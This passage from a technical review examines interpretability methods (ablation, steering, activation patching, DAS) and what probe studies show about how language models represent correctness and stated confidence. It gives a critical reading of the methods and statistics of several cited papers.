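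The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Erasing them caused the largest drop in the table, 87 points, but this removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random caused almost as large a drop.

An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model never uses the property. The model may have used it in an earlier layer. Erasing phrase boundaries in BERT's middle layers, for example, did reduce its accuracy at predicting hidden words. Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

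Redundancy can hide a necessary part in the same way. Suppose a network stores a twice, as h = (a, a), and outputs the sign of h₁ + h₂. Ablating either entry leaves the output unchanged, but after ablating both, the output no longer depends on a. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large models also have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is ablated.

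Erasure can also damage the output by removing something that only correlates with the property. In the network with features a and b, suppose the two always agree in the researcher's data. Then the only activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the difference in means for b points along (1, 0). Ablating that direction turns both activations into (0, 0), so the output is always 0. The researcher would conclude that the network needs b, even though the network doesn't use it.

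Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving BERT the correct label of the erased property and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered in most cases, which suggests that erasure had removed little else of importance. But the check would fail in the example above, because b always equals a in that data, so giving back b would also restore a. Solving this problem requires data in which the two features vary separately. For the same reason, erasing the direction between GSM8K and PopQA questions might make a model worse at mathematics even if the model did not use the distinction between knowledge and reasoning.

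### Pushing along a direction

While ablation tests whether a model needs a direction, steering tests whether a push along it is enough to change the output. A successful push doesn't show that the direction has any effect in ordinary use. Suppose the output of the small network were

y = a + max(0, b − 3)

On real inputs b is 1 or −1, so the second term is always 0 and b has no effect. Steering that raises b by 5 makes it 6 or 4 and increases the output by 3 or 1, but b never takes those values on real inputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how widely v·h varies on real prompts and keeping the steering within that range.

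Even a steering vector of reasonable size can change answers simply by disturbing the model, as random directions did in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment. A fair control therefore uses many random vectors of the same magnitude at the same layer, each tuned like the real direction. Outperforming random vectors is still a fairly low standard, because each is spread over thousands of dimensions, most of which may matter little to the model, whereas a difference in means lies where activations vary. Gjølbye and colleagues' difficulty direction nevertheless did not meet this standard. A stricter control would steer along a direction that separates the same questions by an unrelated property, such as question length.

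### Patching a single direction

Patching keeps the size of the change realistic because it uses a value from another real run. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, researchers compute

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The projection onto v now comes from A, and everything else comes from B. If the model answers as it would for A, v appears to encode the difference between the prompts.

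Makelov and colleagues argue that this appearance can be an illusion. Their simplest example is a network with activation h = (x, 0, x) and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the output is x. The first entry has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every real input, so only the third carries x to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third entry unchanged, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first entry, which normally has no effect, to move the dormant second entry away from 0.

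Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The model had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for directions that carry the order of the names. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

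| What the researchers patched | Reduction of the gap | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP's hidden layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output, because the next matrix maps them to zero. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

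In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. Their experiments gave nearly the same results, but they reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions discoveries about how a network distributes information.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject good explanations. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) clearly carries x. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, not to 5. But they did not rescale the vector to length 1, so the patch moves the projection only part of the way. They expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it makes the output 5, so the good direction passes. The suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes. This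 network has only one output, so both directions have the same connected part after rescaling, and the test can't distinguish them here, although it can in a larger network.

Their criticism of the experiment on GPT-2 is more convincing. They argue that changing 4.2% of answers is hardly a finding, and that a patch can reduce the gap without changing any answers. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that halving the gap with a single direction is a substantial effect, because several components usually contribute to one signal. In their data, the right name was typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Halving that gap in logits reduces the ratio to about 6, a much larger change than in the 0.505 example.

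The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's computation. The MLP result can also be described as two parts of the activation that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out, until patching one breaks the balance. Wu and colleagues consider this hidden structure interesting in itself, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLP layers contain signals that the model computes only to cancel. Under either description, someone testing a probe has reason to patch the whole component too. If that has no effect, the direction alone doesn't explain how the model normally produces its answer.

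### Does the correctness direction influence answers?

*The Confidence Manifold* applies steering, erasure and DAS to correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and read the activation at the last token. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97. Checking whether an activation was closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones worked about as well.

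To estimate how many dimensions the signal occupies, the researchers used partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the label. Probes worked best with 2 to 8 of these directions, depending on the model. For GPT-2, AUROC was 0.718 with one direction, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. Overfitting would also produce the drop at 32, because every added direction is fitted to the same limited set of labels. The best number therefore depends partly on the amount of data and the method. For Qwen2 7B, it was 5 in the main analysis and 12 in another, where 8 did almost as well.

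The paper uses DAS to argue that the correctness signal has at most five causal dimensions in the five models tested. However, the researchers ran DAS on stored activations, without running the language models. DAS learned which dimensions to swap between right and wrong answers to flip a classifier's prediction, so the result only concerns what affects the classifier. Even for the classifier, using a single dimension came within about 0.01 of the best AUROC in all five models.

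The erasure test has the same limitation. Removing one direction reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.48 in Llama 3.2 3B, and to about 0.5 in the four other models tested. This shows that a linear probe relies on the direction, but not that the model does. Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the erased information by having it predict words after the erasure.

Only the steering experiment ran the language models on changed activations. For six models, the researchers took a direction from 200 questions and used it to steer answers to the other 617. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest push towards wrong answers and the strongest push towards right ones.

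| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Random direction, made orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction worked as predicted in all six models. If the models were independent and each result were equally likely to go either way, all six would match the prediction 1 time in 64. In five models, the learned direction also had a clearly larger effect than the controls.

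In Gemma, the controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did. The paper still counts Gemma as a success by subtracting the orthogonal control's effect from the learned direction's effect, 2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3 points. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Reversing the control vector would have swapped the two ends of the scale and given about 2.8 − 4.5 = −1.7 points.

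The two controls are nearly the same vector, because a random direction is already almost orthogonal to the learned one. Their results still differ by up to 1.4 points, which gives some idea of the noise. The paper's test for Qwen2 7B treats the two ends of the scale as separate samples. With that kind of test, an effect must be about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Three of the six effects are smaller than that, although a test that compared answers to the same question would be more sensitive.

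The scoring is another weakness. A program counted an answer as right if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's right answers than with its wrong ones, so steering could improve the score by changing a model's wording, for example by making it write "no" more often. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that this method often disagreed with a language model judge about which answers were right, so they did not report how well their detector works on freely written answers.

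The steering results are reasonable evidence that the direction can influence what most of these models write, but they don't show that the models normally rely on it. A comparison with P(True) suggests that Qwen2 7B fails to use some of what the probe reads. On TruthfulQA, distance to the two averages had an AUROC of 0.93, while the model's own judgement of whether an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.48. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were 0.97 and 0.95. The model may have accepted some of TruthfulQA's misconceptions although its activations distinguished them from the right answers. But the detector may also have picked up wording typical of TruthfulQA's right answers. The researchers ruled out length as an explanation, but their paraphrases only added phrases such as "In other words" before the same answers.

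The detector also did much worse on the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.688 for answers Qwen2 7B chose and 0.957 for supplied answers. Multiple-choice questions would also allow a better test of whether the model uses the correctness direction, since a program can score the chosen letter exactly. The researchers could erase that direction while the model answers, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drops from erasing random directions and directions for unrelated properties. A clearly larger drop would show that the model's accuracy depends on something in the correctness direction, though it could be a feature that only correlates with correctness.

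## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

When Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer, it relies partly on information that was already in its activations before the prompt asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues showed this by changing activations at different tokens and measuring how the rating changed. They also argue that this information is a separate evaluation of the answer rather than a summary of token probabilities, but that is harder to show.

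### Computed on request or stored in advance?

Two hypotheses differ on when a model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it from the question and answer only when the prompt asks for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model forms an estimate while processing the answer, stores it in the activations, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating.

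Two other hypotheses about what the rating reflects come from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer, which in a language model is token probability. In a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer, so an answer with a high token probability can still get a low rating.

Evidence that a model stores its confidence as it answers is not evidence that it evaluates the answer separately, because the stored value could be just a summary of token probability. A model could also wait to evaluate its answer thoroughly until asked for its confidence.

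A purely first-order system can't rate another answer above the one it chose, because it always chooses the answer it finds most probable. Kumaran and colleagues also argue from this that it can't detect its own errors, but that is too strong, because it could still report low confidence in its choice. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each. The first name is its best answer, but the same probabilities imply a 70% chance that it is wrong, so the model could report low confidence without any separate evaluation.

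### The newline and the colon

Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions and got 77.4% right. A second prompt showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by a newline, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model had to name a class without any reasoning.

The experiments focus on the newline directly after the answer and on the final colon, from which the model produces its rating. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the newline can't reflect the request that follows. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before it processed the request.

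However, the storage may be less automatic than the researchers suggest. The second prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which is a hint that an assessment is coming. The model also receives this answer as input instead of generating it. The researchers point out that a transformer computes the same activations either way, but this holds only if the preceding text is the same. The text differed here, because the confidence instructions came before the question when Gemma wrote its answers.

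### Four ways of changing the activations

To steer Gemma's stated confidence, the researchers took its mean activation on 25 questions it rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the mean on 25 it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

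For patching, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced confident ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one token and one layer, and measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If the rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, the patch would raise it to about 0.24.

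Mean ablation replaced an activation with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. The swap experiment copied the activation from one question into another with a similar number of tokens. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disturbance caused by inserting any activation from another question.

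| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Shift towards the other question's rating, peak at layer 26 | Same shift, at later layers | No effect |

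The large effects at the colon are unsurprising, since the model reads its rating from there. The order of the layers is more informative because it is consistent with information flowing from the newline to the colon.

The effects at the newline are also unlikely to come from a general disturbance, because the same interventions changed the next token's activation by about as much without affecting the rating. The paper reports that activations at the newline from different prompts normally have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The weaker steering stayed within this range and still affected the rating. The stronger steering reduced the similarity to the original activation to between 0.992 and 0.994, which is outside the range, although the paper describes all the changes as within it.

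It is less certain what the activation at the newline stores. A low-confidence question may concern an obscure person, and swapping the whole activation copies information about that obscurity along with any stored rating. The model might instead store the inputs to a rating, such as how familiar the subject is, and combine them only when asked for one. Steering has the same ambiguity if the 25 low-rated questions were mostly about obscure subjects.

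Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, so the newline may be one of several places where the model stores relevant information. The researchers left that last token out of their later analyses because its activation represents the answer itself as well as any evaluation of it.

### Blocking attention

To trace how information reaches the confidence rating, the researchers prevented some tokens from attending to others. The table shows how often this changed the class that Gemma output.

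| Tokens that can't attend | What they can't attend to | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon | Question and answer | About 10% |
| All later tokens | Newline | 20% |
| All later tokens | Last answer token | 50% |
| All later tokens except the newline | Last answer token | 20% |
| All later tokens | Whole answer | 70% |
| All later tokens except the newline | Whole answer | 40% |

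The colon doesn't need to attend directly to the question or answer, which is evidence against the simplest just-in-time hypothesis. Blocking its attention to the newline also had no effect, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them can relay the information.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with a very short request for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline now changed about 21% of ratings, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. The control again changed about 10%, so the effect of the direct route is about 11 percentage points. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked earlier, at layers 22 to 28.

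Kumaran and colleagues conclude that cached retrieval is the dominant route, though not the only one. The results in the table support a weaker claim. When no later token could attend to the newline, 80% of ratings stayed the same. When the newline was the only later token that could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed. Much of the information must therefore take other routes. Some of these pass through the instructions, where the model could compute confidence after processing the request for a rating. Others may start from an estimate stored in the answer's own tokens, which would still count as storage.

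### How much of the rating can a probe read?

The researchers used ridge regression to predict the stated confidence for 3,000 questions. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variation (R² = 0.10).

The paper gives two much higher figures for activations at the newline, 0.38 and about 0.75, which measure different things. The first is what the activations add to the six summaries:

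R²(activations and summaries) − R²(summaries) = 0.38

The total explained by token probability and activations together is therefore about 0.48. The second figure, 0.75, is the total for activations alone, from a separate analysis in which the researchers tuned the ridge penalty. The analysis that gave 0.38 used a fixed, very weak penalty on 5,376 entries per activation, so overfitting probably explains much of the gap. Token probability alone explains 0.10, so if the tuned result is right, the activations add at least 0.65.

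With either figure, stated confidence is clearly more than a linear readout of these six summaries. But the summaries measure confidence in one particular wording, and a first-order signal could instead measure confidence in the underlying fact, such as the combined probability of every phrasing of the answer. The researchers didn't include agreement between repeated samples, which would estimate this, among their baselines.

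They also tested the colon just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there didn't affect the rating, and a probe reached an R² of only about 0.2. This is better evidence against a simple first-order account, because the rating doesn't seem to depend on the activation that produces the answer's first token.

A separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's average token probability distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for its stated confidence.

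Probes could also read both confidence and correctness from the token after the newline. But every intervention there failed, so again the output didn't seem to depend on that information.

### Other models, and answers with reasoning

The newline had a similar role when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics problems from BigMath, of which it got 40.2% right. Patching, ablation and swapping also worked at the newline in Qwen 2.5 7B, but steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma. The researchers suppressed written reasoning in all of these experiments to make the flow of information easier to trace, and they note that companies often have models grade text without reasoning to save money.

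They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching the newline restored much of its confidence, and swaps shifted its ratings, mainly upwards. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", so most had little room to rise and there were few low ratings to study.

Ablating the newline in Magistral had no more effect than ablating the next token. A probe could decode the rating about as well from the last token of the reasoning as from the newline, so the model probably has several copies of the information. In this model, the newline is sufficient but not necessary to influence the rating.

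In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence. The ratings improved greatly when they forced it to reason at length before its final answer. The reasoning in such models seems to supply information that a short answer doesn't, which is another reason not to generalise from short answers.

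The paper discloses that all the researchers work for the company that develops Gemma. The pattern also appears in Qwen and Magistral, so it isn't limited to the company's own model, but the same team produced those results.

### Does the same signal help a model find its errors?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the activation at the newline also matters when a model checks its own answers. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it was shown each answer, replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct, and then gave a second answer.

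When asked to check its answers, the model replied Y to 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Among the wrong answers, token probability predicted the Y or N reply at about chance level (AUROC about 0.5), while stated confidence reached 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis. A probe at the newline reached 0.958, although the model had not yet seen the instruction to check its answer. The reply is therefore largely predictable before the request, which fits the idea that the model has already stored an evaluation of its answer.

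This is also the strongest evidence in these studies against a first-order account, because stated confidence and error detection share information that token probability lacks. The probe still helped predict whether the model would change its answer after the researchers controlled for difficulty, measured as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. However, this share doesn't measure how often the samples agree with the answer the model gave, so controlling for it doesn't rule out a first-order signal about the fact rather than the wording.

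The weights of the probe for the Y or N reply and those of a probe for difficulty had a cosine similarity of 0.007, which the researchers also present as evidence that error detection is independent of difficulty. But random directions in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so the regression that included difficulty is better evidence.

To measure the effect of interventions, the researchers used d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two categories apart:

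d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

where z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer's tokens reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. That is a recovery of 0.80 / 1.08, or 74%, three times the recovery for stated confidence.

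Ablating the newline alone had no detectable effect on error detection. Ablating the last answer token seriously impaired it, but mainly in earlier layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the answer token's information removed and 0.31 with both tokens' information removed, so the two appear to carry overlapping information. As in Magistral, the model can still detect errors without the newline as long as other copies of the information remain.

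The evidence that the newline reveals which errors the model can fix is weaker. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers and got about a third of these right on the second attempt. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the combination of token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the Y or N reply scored 0.475. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, although it is unclear from the paper whether that score comes from the same 856 cases. With so few cases, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.02, so the probe may be no better than that classifier.

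The researchers also tested the probe for the Y or N reply on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on MNLI reached an AUROC of 0.868 on MNLI and 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on MNLI. The error-detection signal therefore transfers unevenly between knowledge and reasoning questions, as correctness signals do.

### Does confidence influence what the model does?

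A model that can use its confidence should decline to answer when that confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then got the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

The probabilities from the first round, rescaled to improve calibration, predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, when confidence was 0.1 higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower. Question difficulty and the ease of finding relevant text by search were much weaker predictors of abstention.

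The researchers then steered Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, at layers 30 to 40. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

This is a large effect, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers computed it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred answering. They applied it at the token where the model makes its choice. Steering could therefore have made the fifth option more or less likely without first changing how confident the model was in its answer.

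This doubt remains after their further analysis, which attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the other options. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. A measure of confidence that includes the probability of abstaining will therefore explain abstention almost by definition. A better test would use a direction computed from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain.

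The results for stated confidence avoid this problem because the researchers collected it without offering the fifth option. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty, although it was worse than token probability at predicting whether the answer was right. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers consider this consistent with a second-order account but not proof of one.

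In the abstention study, a probe at the colon before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 20% in the study of open-ended answers. The format may explain the difference. When the prompt lists four options, the model can compare them before it answers, whereas an open-ended answer doesn't exist until the model writes it.

A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), used another abstention experiment to test whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. The conclusion in its title qualifies the idea that the newline stores an evaluation of answer quality, because a signal can be separate from token probability and still mostly reflect how committed the model is to its answer.

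### Evidence from another group

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues at the University of Virginia had two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They focused on cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for a high rating, so the model had favoured its own wrong answer over the correct one. They then searched for the connections between components that carried this difference to the last token of the prompt.

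Keeping only 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved more than 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and later parts of each model, and most of them were the same across the three datasets.

Late processing at the last token fits the later stage of the route in Gemma, but the components there could either retrieve a stored confidence estimate from an earlier token or help compute one on request. Zhao and colleagues didn't intervene at the newline after the answer, so their study doesn't replicate the central finding. Patching that newline between prompts with right and wrong answers in their two models would test whether it carries the inflated confidence.

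## Why does stated confidence differ from what a probe reads?

Stated confidence differs from a probe's estimate partly because models are bad at putting usable information into words, and partly because the probe learns from graded answers that the model never saw. Most experiments can't separate these two causes, although researchers often say that the model knows more than it says.

Stated confidence and a probe's estimate can differ in scale or in how they rank answers, and rescaling fixes only differences in scale. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested had a scale problem. When it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the problem was ranking, because stated confidence barely ranked trivia answers.

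### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models represent their likely accuracy and their stated confidence separately. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model had to solve a problem. In the second, it had to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, but not solve it. In the third, it had to give a rating and then a solution.

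The researchers estimated accuracy by sampling 50 answers to each question. They trained ridge regression probes on the activation at the last token of each prompt. The accuracy probe, trained on activations from the first prompt, reached a test R² of 0.55, and the confidence probe, trained on activations from the second, reached 0.85. The cosine similarity between the two weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations encode how likely it is to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

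The abstract describes this as consistent across three models and four datasets, but the paper gives probe scores and cosines only for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. The 0.85 is also less surprising than it looks. The confidence prompt ends with a colon, after which the model must state its rating, so a probe at the colon reads the rating the model is about to give.

### Why a cosine near zero says little

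Qwen's activations have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, and rarely exceeds 0.04. The two probes are therefore about as far apart as random directions. But two probes for the same property could be nearly as far apart if noise dominated their weights. Training two accuracy probes on separate halves of the questions would show what cosine to expect between probes for the same property.

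Probes with orthogonal weights can also produce strongly correlated scores. Suppose an activation has two entries with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the accuracy probe has weights (1, 0) and the confidence probe has weights (0, 1), the cosine between the weights is zero. But each score is just one of the entries, so the scores also have a correlation of 0.9, and a question that scores high on one probe will usually score high on the other.

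A clearly negative cosine between two sets of weights also doesn't show that their scores move in opposite directions. With the same two entries, the weights (1, −0.9) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.67, but the covariance of their scores is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

A more informative comparison is the correlation between the scores themselves. For two probes applied to the same activations, with covariance matrix Σ, it is

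correlation = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

which gives 0.9 for the first pair of weights and 0 for the second. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* calls this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. In Llama 3.3 70B, it predicted how well a truth probe would transfer to another dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Some of this success is built in, because a probe whose scores match those of a near-perfect probe must also perform well. But the ordinary cosine missed much of the relationship, probably because the activations varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect the scores.

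When probes read activations from different prompts, as Miao and Ungar's main probes do, researchers can still pair the two probes' scores for each question and correlate them. They should also correlate stated confidence with accuracy directly, without probes, because two probes that predict their targets well can have unrelated scores only if the targets are themselves loosely related. If stated confidence had risen in exact proportion to accuracy, both probes would have been predicting the same quantity, and with R² values of 0.85 and 0.55, their scores would have had a correlation of at least 0.42, whatever the angle between their weights.

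Miao and Ungar give better evidence than the cosine in their appendix, where they used the same activations for accuracy and confidence and extracted several predictive directions for each. The strongest correlation between any combination of five accuracy directions and any combination of five confidence directions was 0.40, or 16% shared variance. Removing ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its R², and removing ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%.

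These tests suggest that the two signals are largely separate before the model answers. However, the accuracy signal was weak in the shared activations, where the part of R² specific to accuracy was 0.17 to 0.28. Accuracy information that the extracted directions missed might still overlap with stated confidence.

### Does solving a problem reverse the relationship?

Miao and Ungar also used differences in mean activations to compute two directions, one from low-confidence to high-confidence questions and the other from low-accuracy to high-accuracy questions. When they prompted for confidence alone, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. When they prompted for a confidence rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that models mistake effort on a hard problem for a sign of success.

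A cosine of +0.26 is about 15 times the typical value for random directions, so by this method the two directions aren't orthogonal even in the simpler case. The ridge probes gave a different result because they also adjust for correlations between entries.

Reasoning can't explain the negative cosine, because the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written either the rating or the solution. The third (joint) prompt also asks for the rating first. The prompts differ in wording, though, and the confidence prompt ends just before the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the answer.

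A difference in means also includes everything that varies with the label. If long problems had low accuracy but slightly higher ratings under the joint prompt, length alone could make the cosine strongly negative. The paper doesn't report the correlation between ratings and accuracy under that prompt. That correlation would show whether the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to get wrong.

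Steering gives clearer evidence that a confidence direction affects what the model states. On MATH, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest push down and 86% with the strongest push up. These pushes were very large, at three quarters of the average activation's length, and the paper reports no control with random directions. According to the methods section, the researchers also varied confidence by adding notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to keep stated confidence below 20 for most problems. The resulting direction may partly represent the instruction to sound unsure rather than an assessment of the problem.

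### Errors in earlier steps

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether models detect errors in their own context. They generated arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one, multiplying by ten or changing the unit. The models then continued from the wrong result. Linear probes distinguished contexts with an error from those without one, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups, which used Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

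Other signals were poor at detecting the errors. The best measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. When the prompt required a confidence score, the models almost always chose one end of the scale or the other, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores. Without such a prompt, the standard models never expressed doubt.

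Much of the probe's success may come from the visible text. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the average of all token vectors at layer 0 had an AUROC of about 0.91. Layer 0 comes before any attention or MLP step, so the probe could only use which tokens were present, such as unusual digits or units. This conflicts with Goel and colleagues' explanation that the model had already processed the error by the time it reached later tokens. Their probes did generalise to types of error missing from the training data, with AUROCs above 0.91. Testing a text classifier in the same way would show how much of this performance requires the model's activations.

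The probe and the stated confidence also measure different things. The probe predicts whether an earlier step contains an error, while the model rates its final answer. The standard models got only 23–31% of the problems right without an inserted error, and inserting one lowered accuracy by no more than 8 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore lower its average confidence only slightly after an inserted error. Asking the model whether an earlier step is wrong would be a fairer test of whether it can report what the probe detects.

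Goel and colleagues found that the same probe was no better than chance at predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. There were few such cases. For Qwen3 4B, the reported accuracies of 29.1% and 27.9% match 25 and 24 right answers out of 86, so at most 25 answers can have changed from right to wrong. With so few cases, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07. The probe had also learned to give a high score to every context with an error, so its training didn't reward ranking those contexts by their consequences. A probe trained directly on cases where an error made the final answer wrong might do better.

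### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where most of a model's apparently hidden knowledge was already in its output. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether the proposed conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

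If the model has to choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the difference between their logits:

m = u·h

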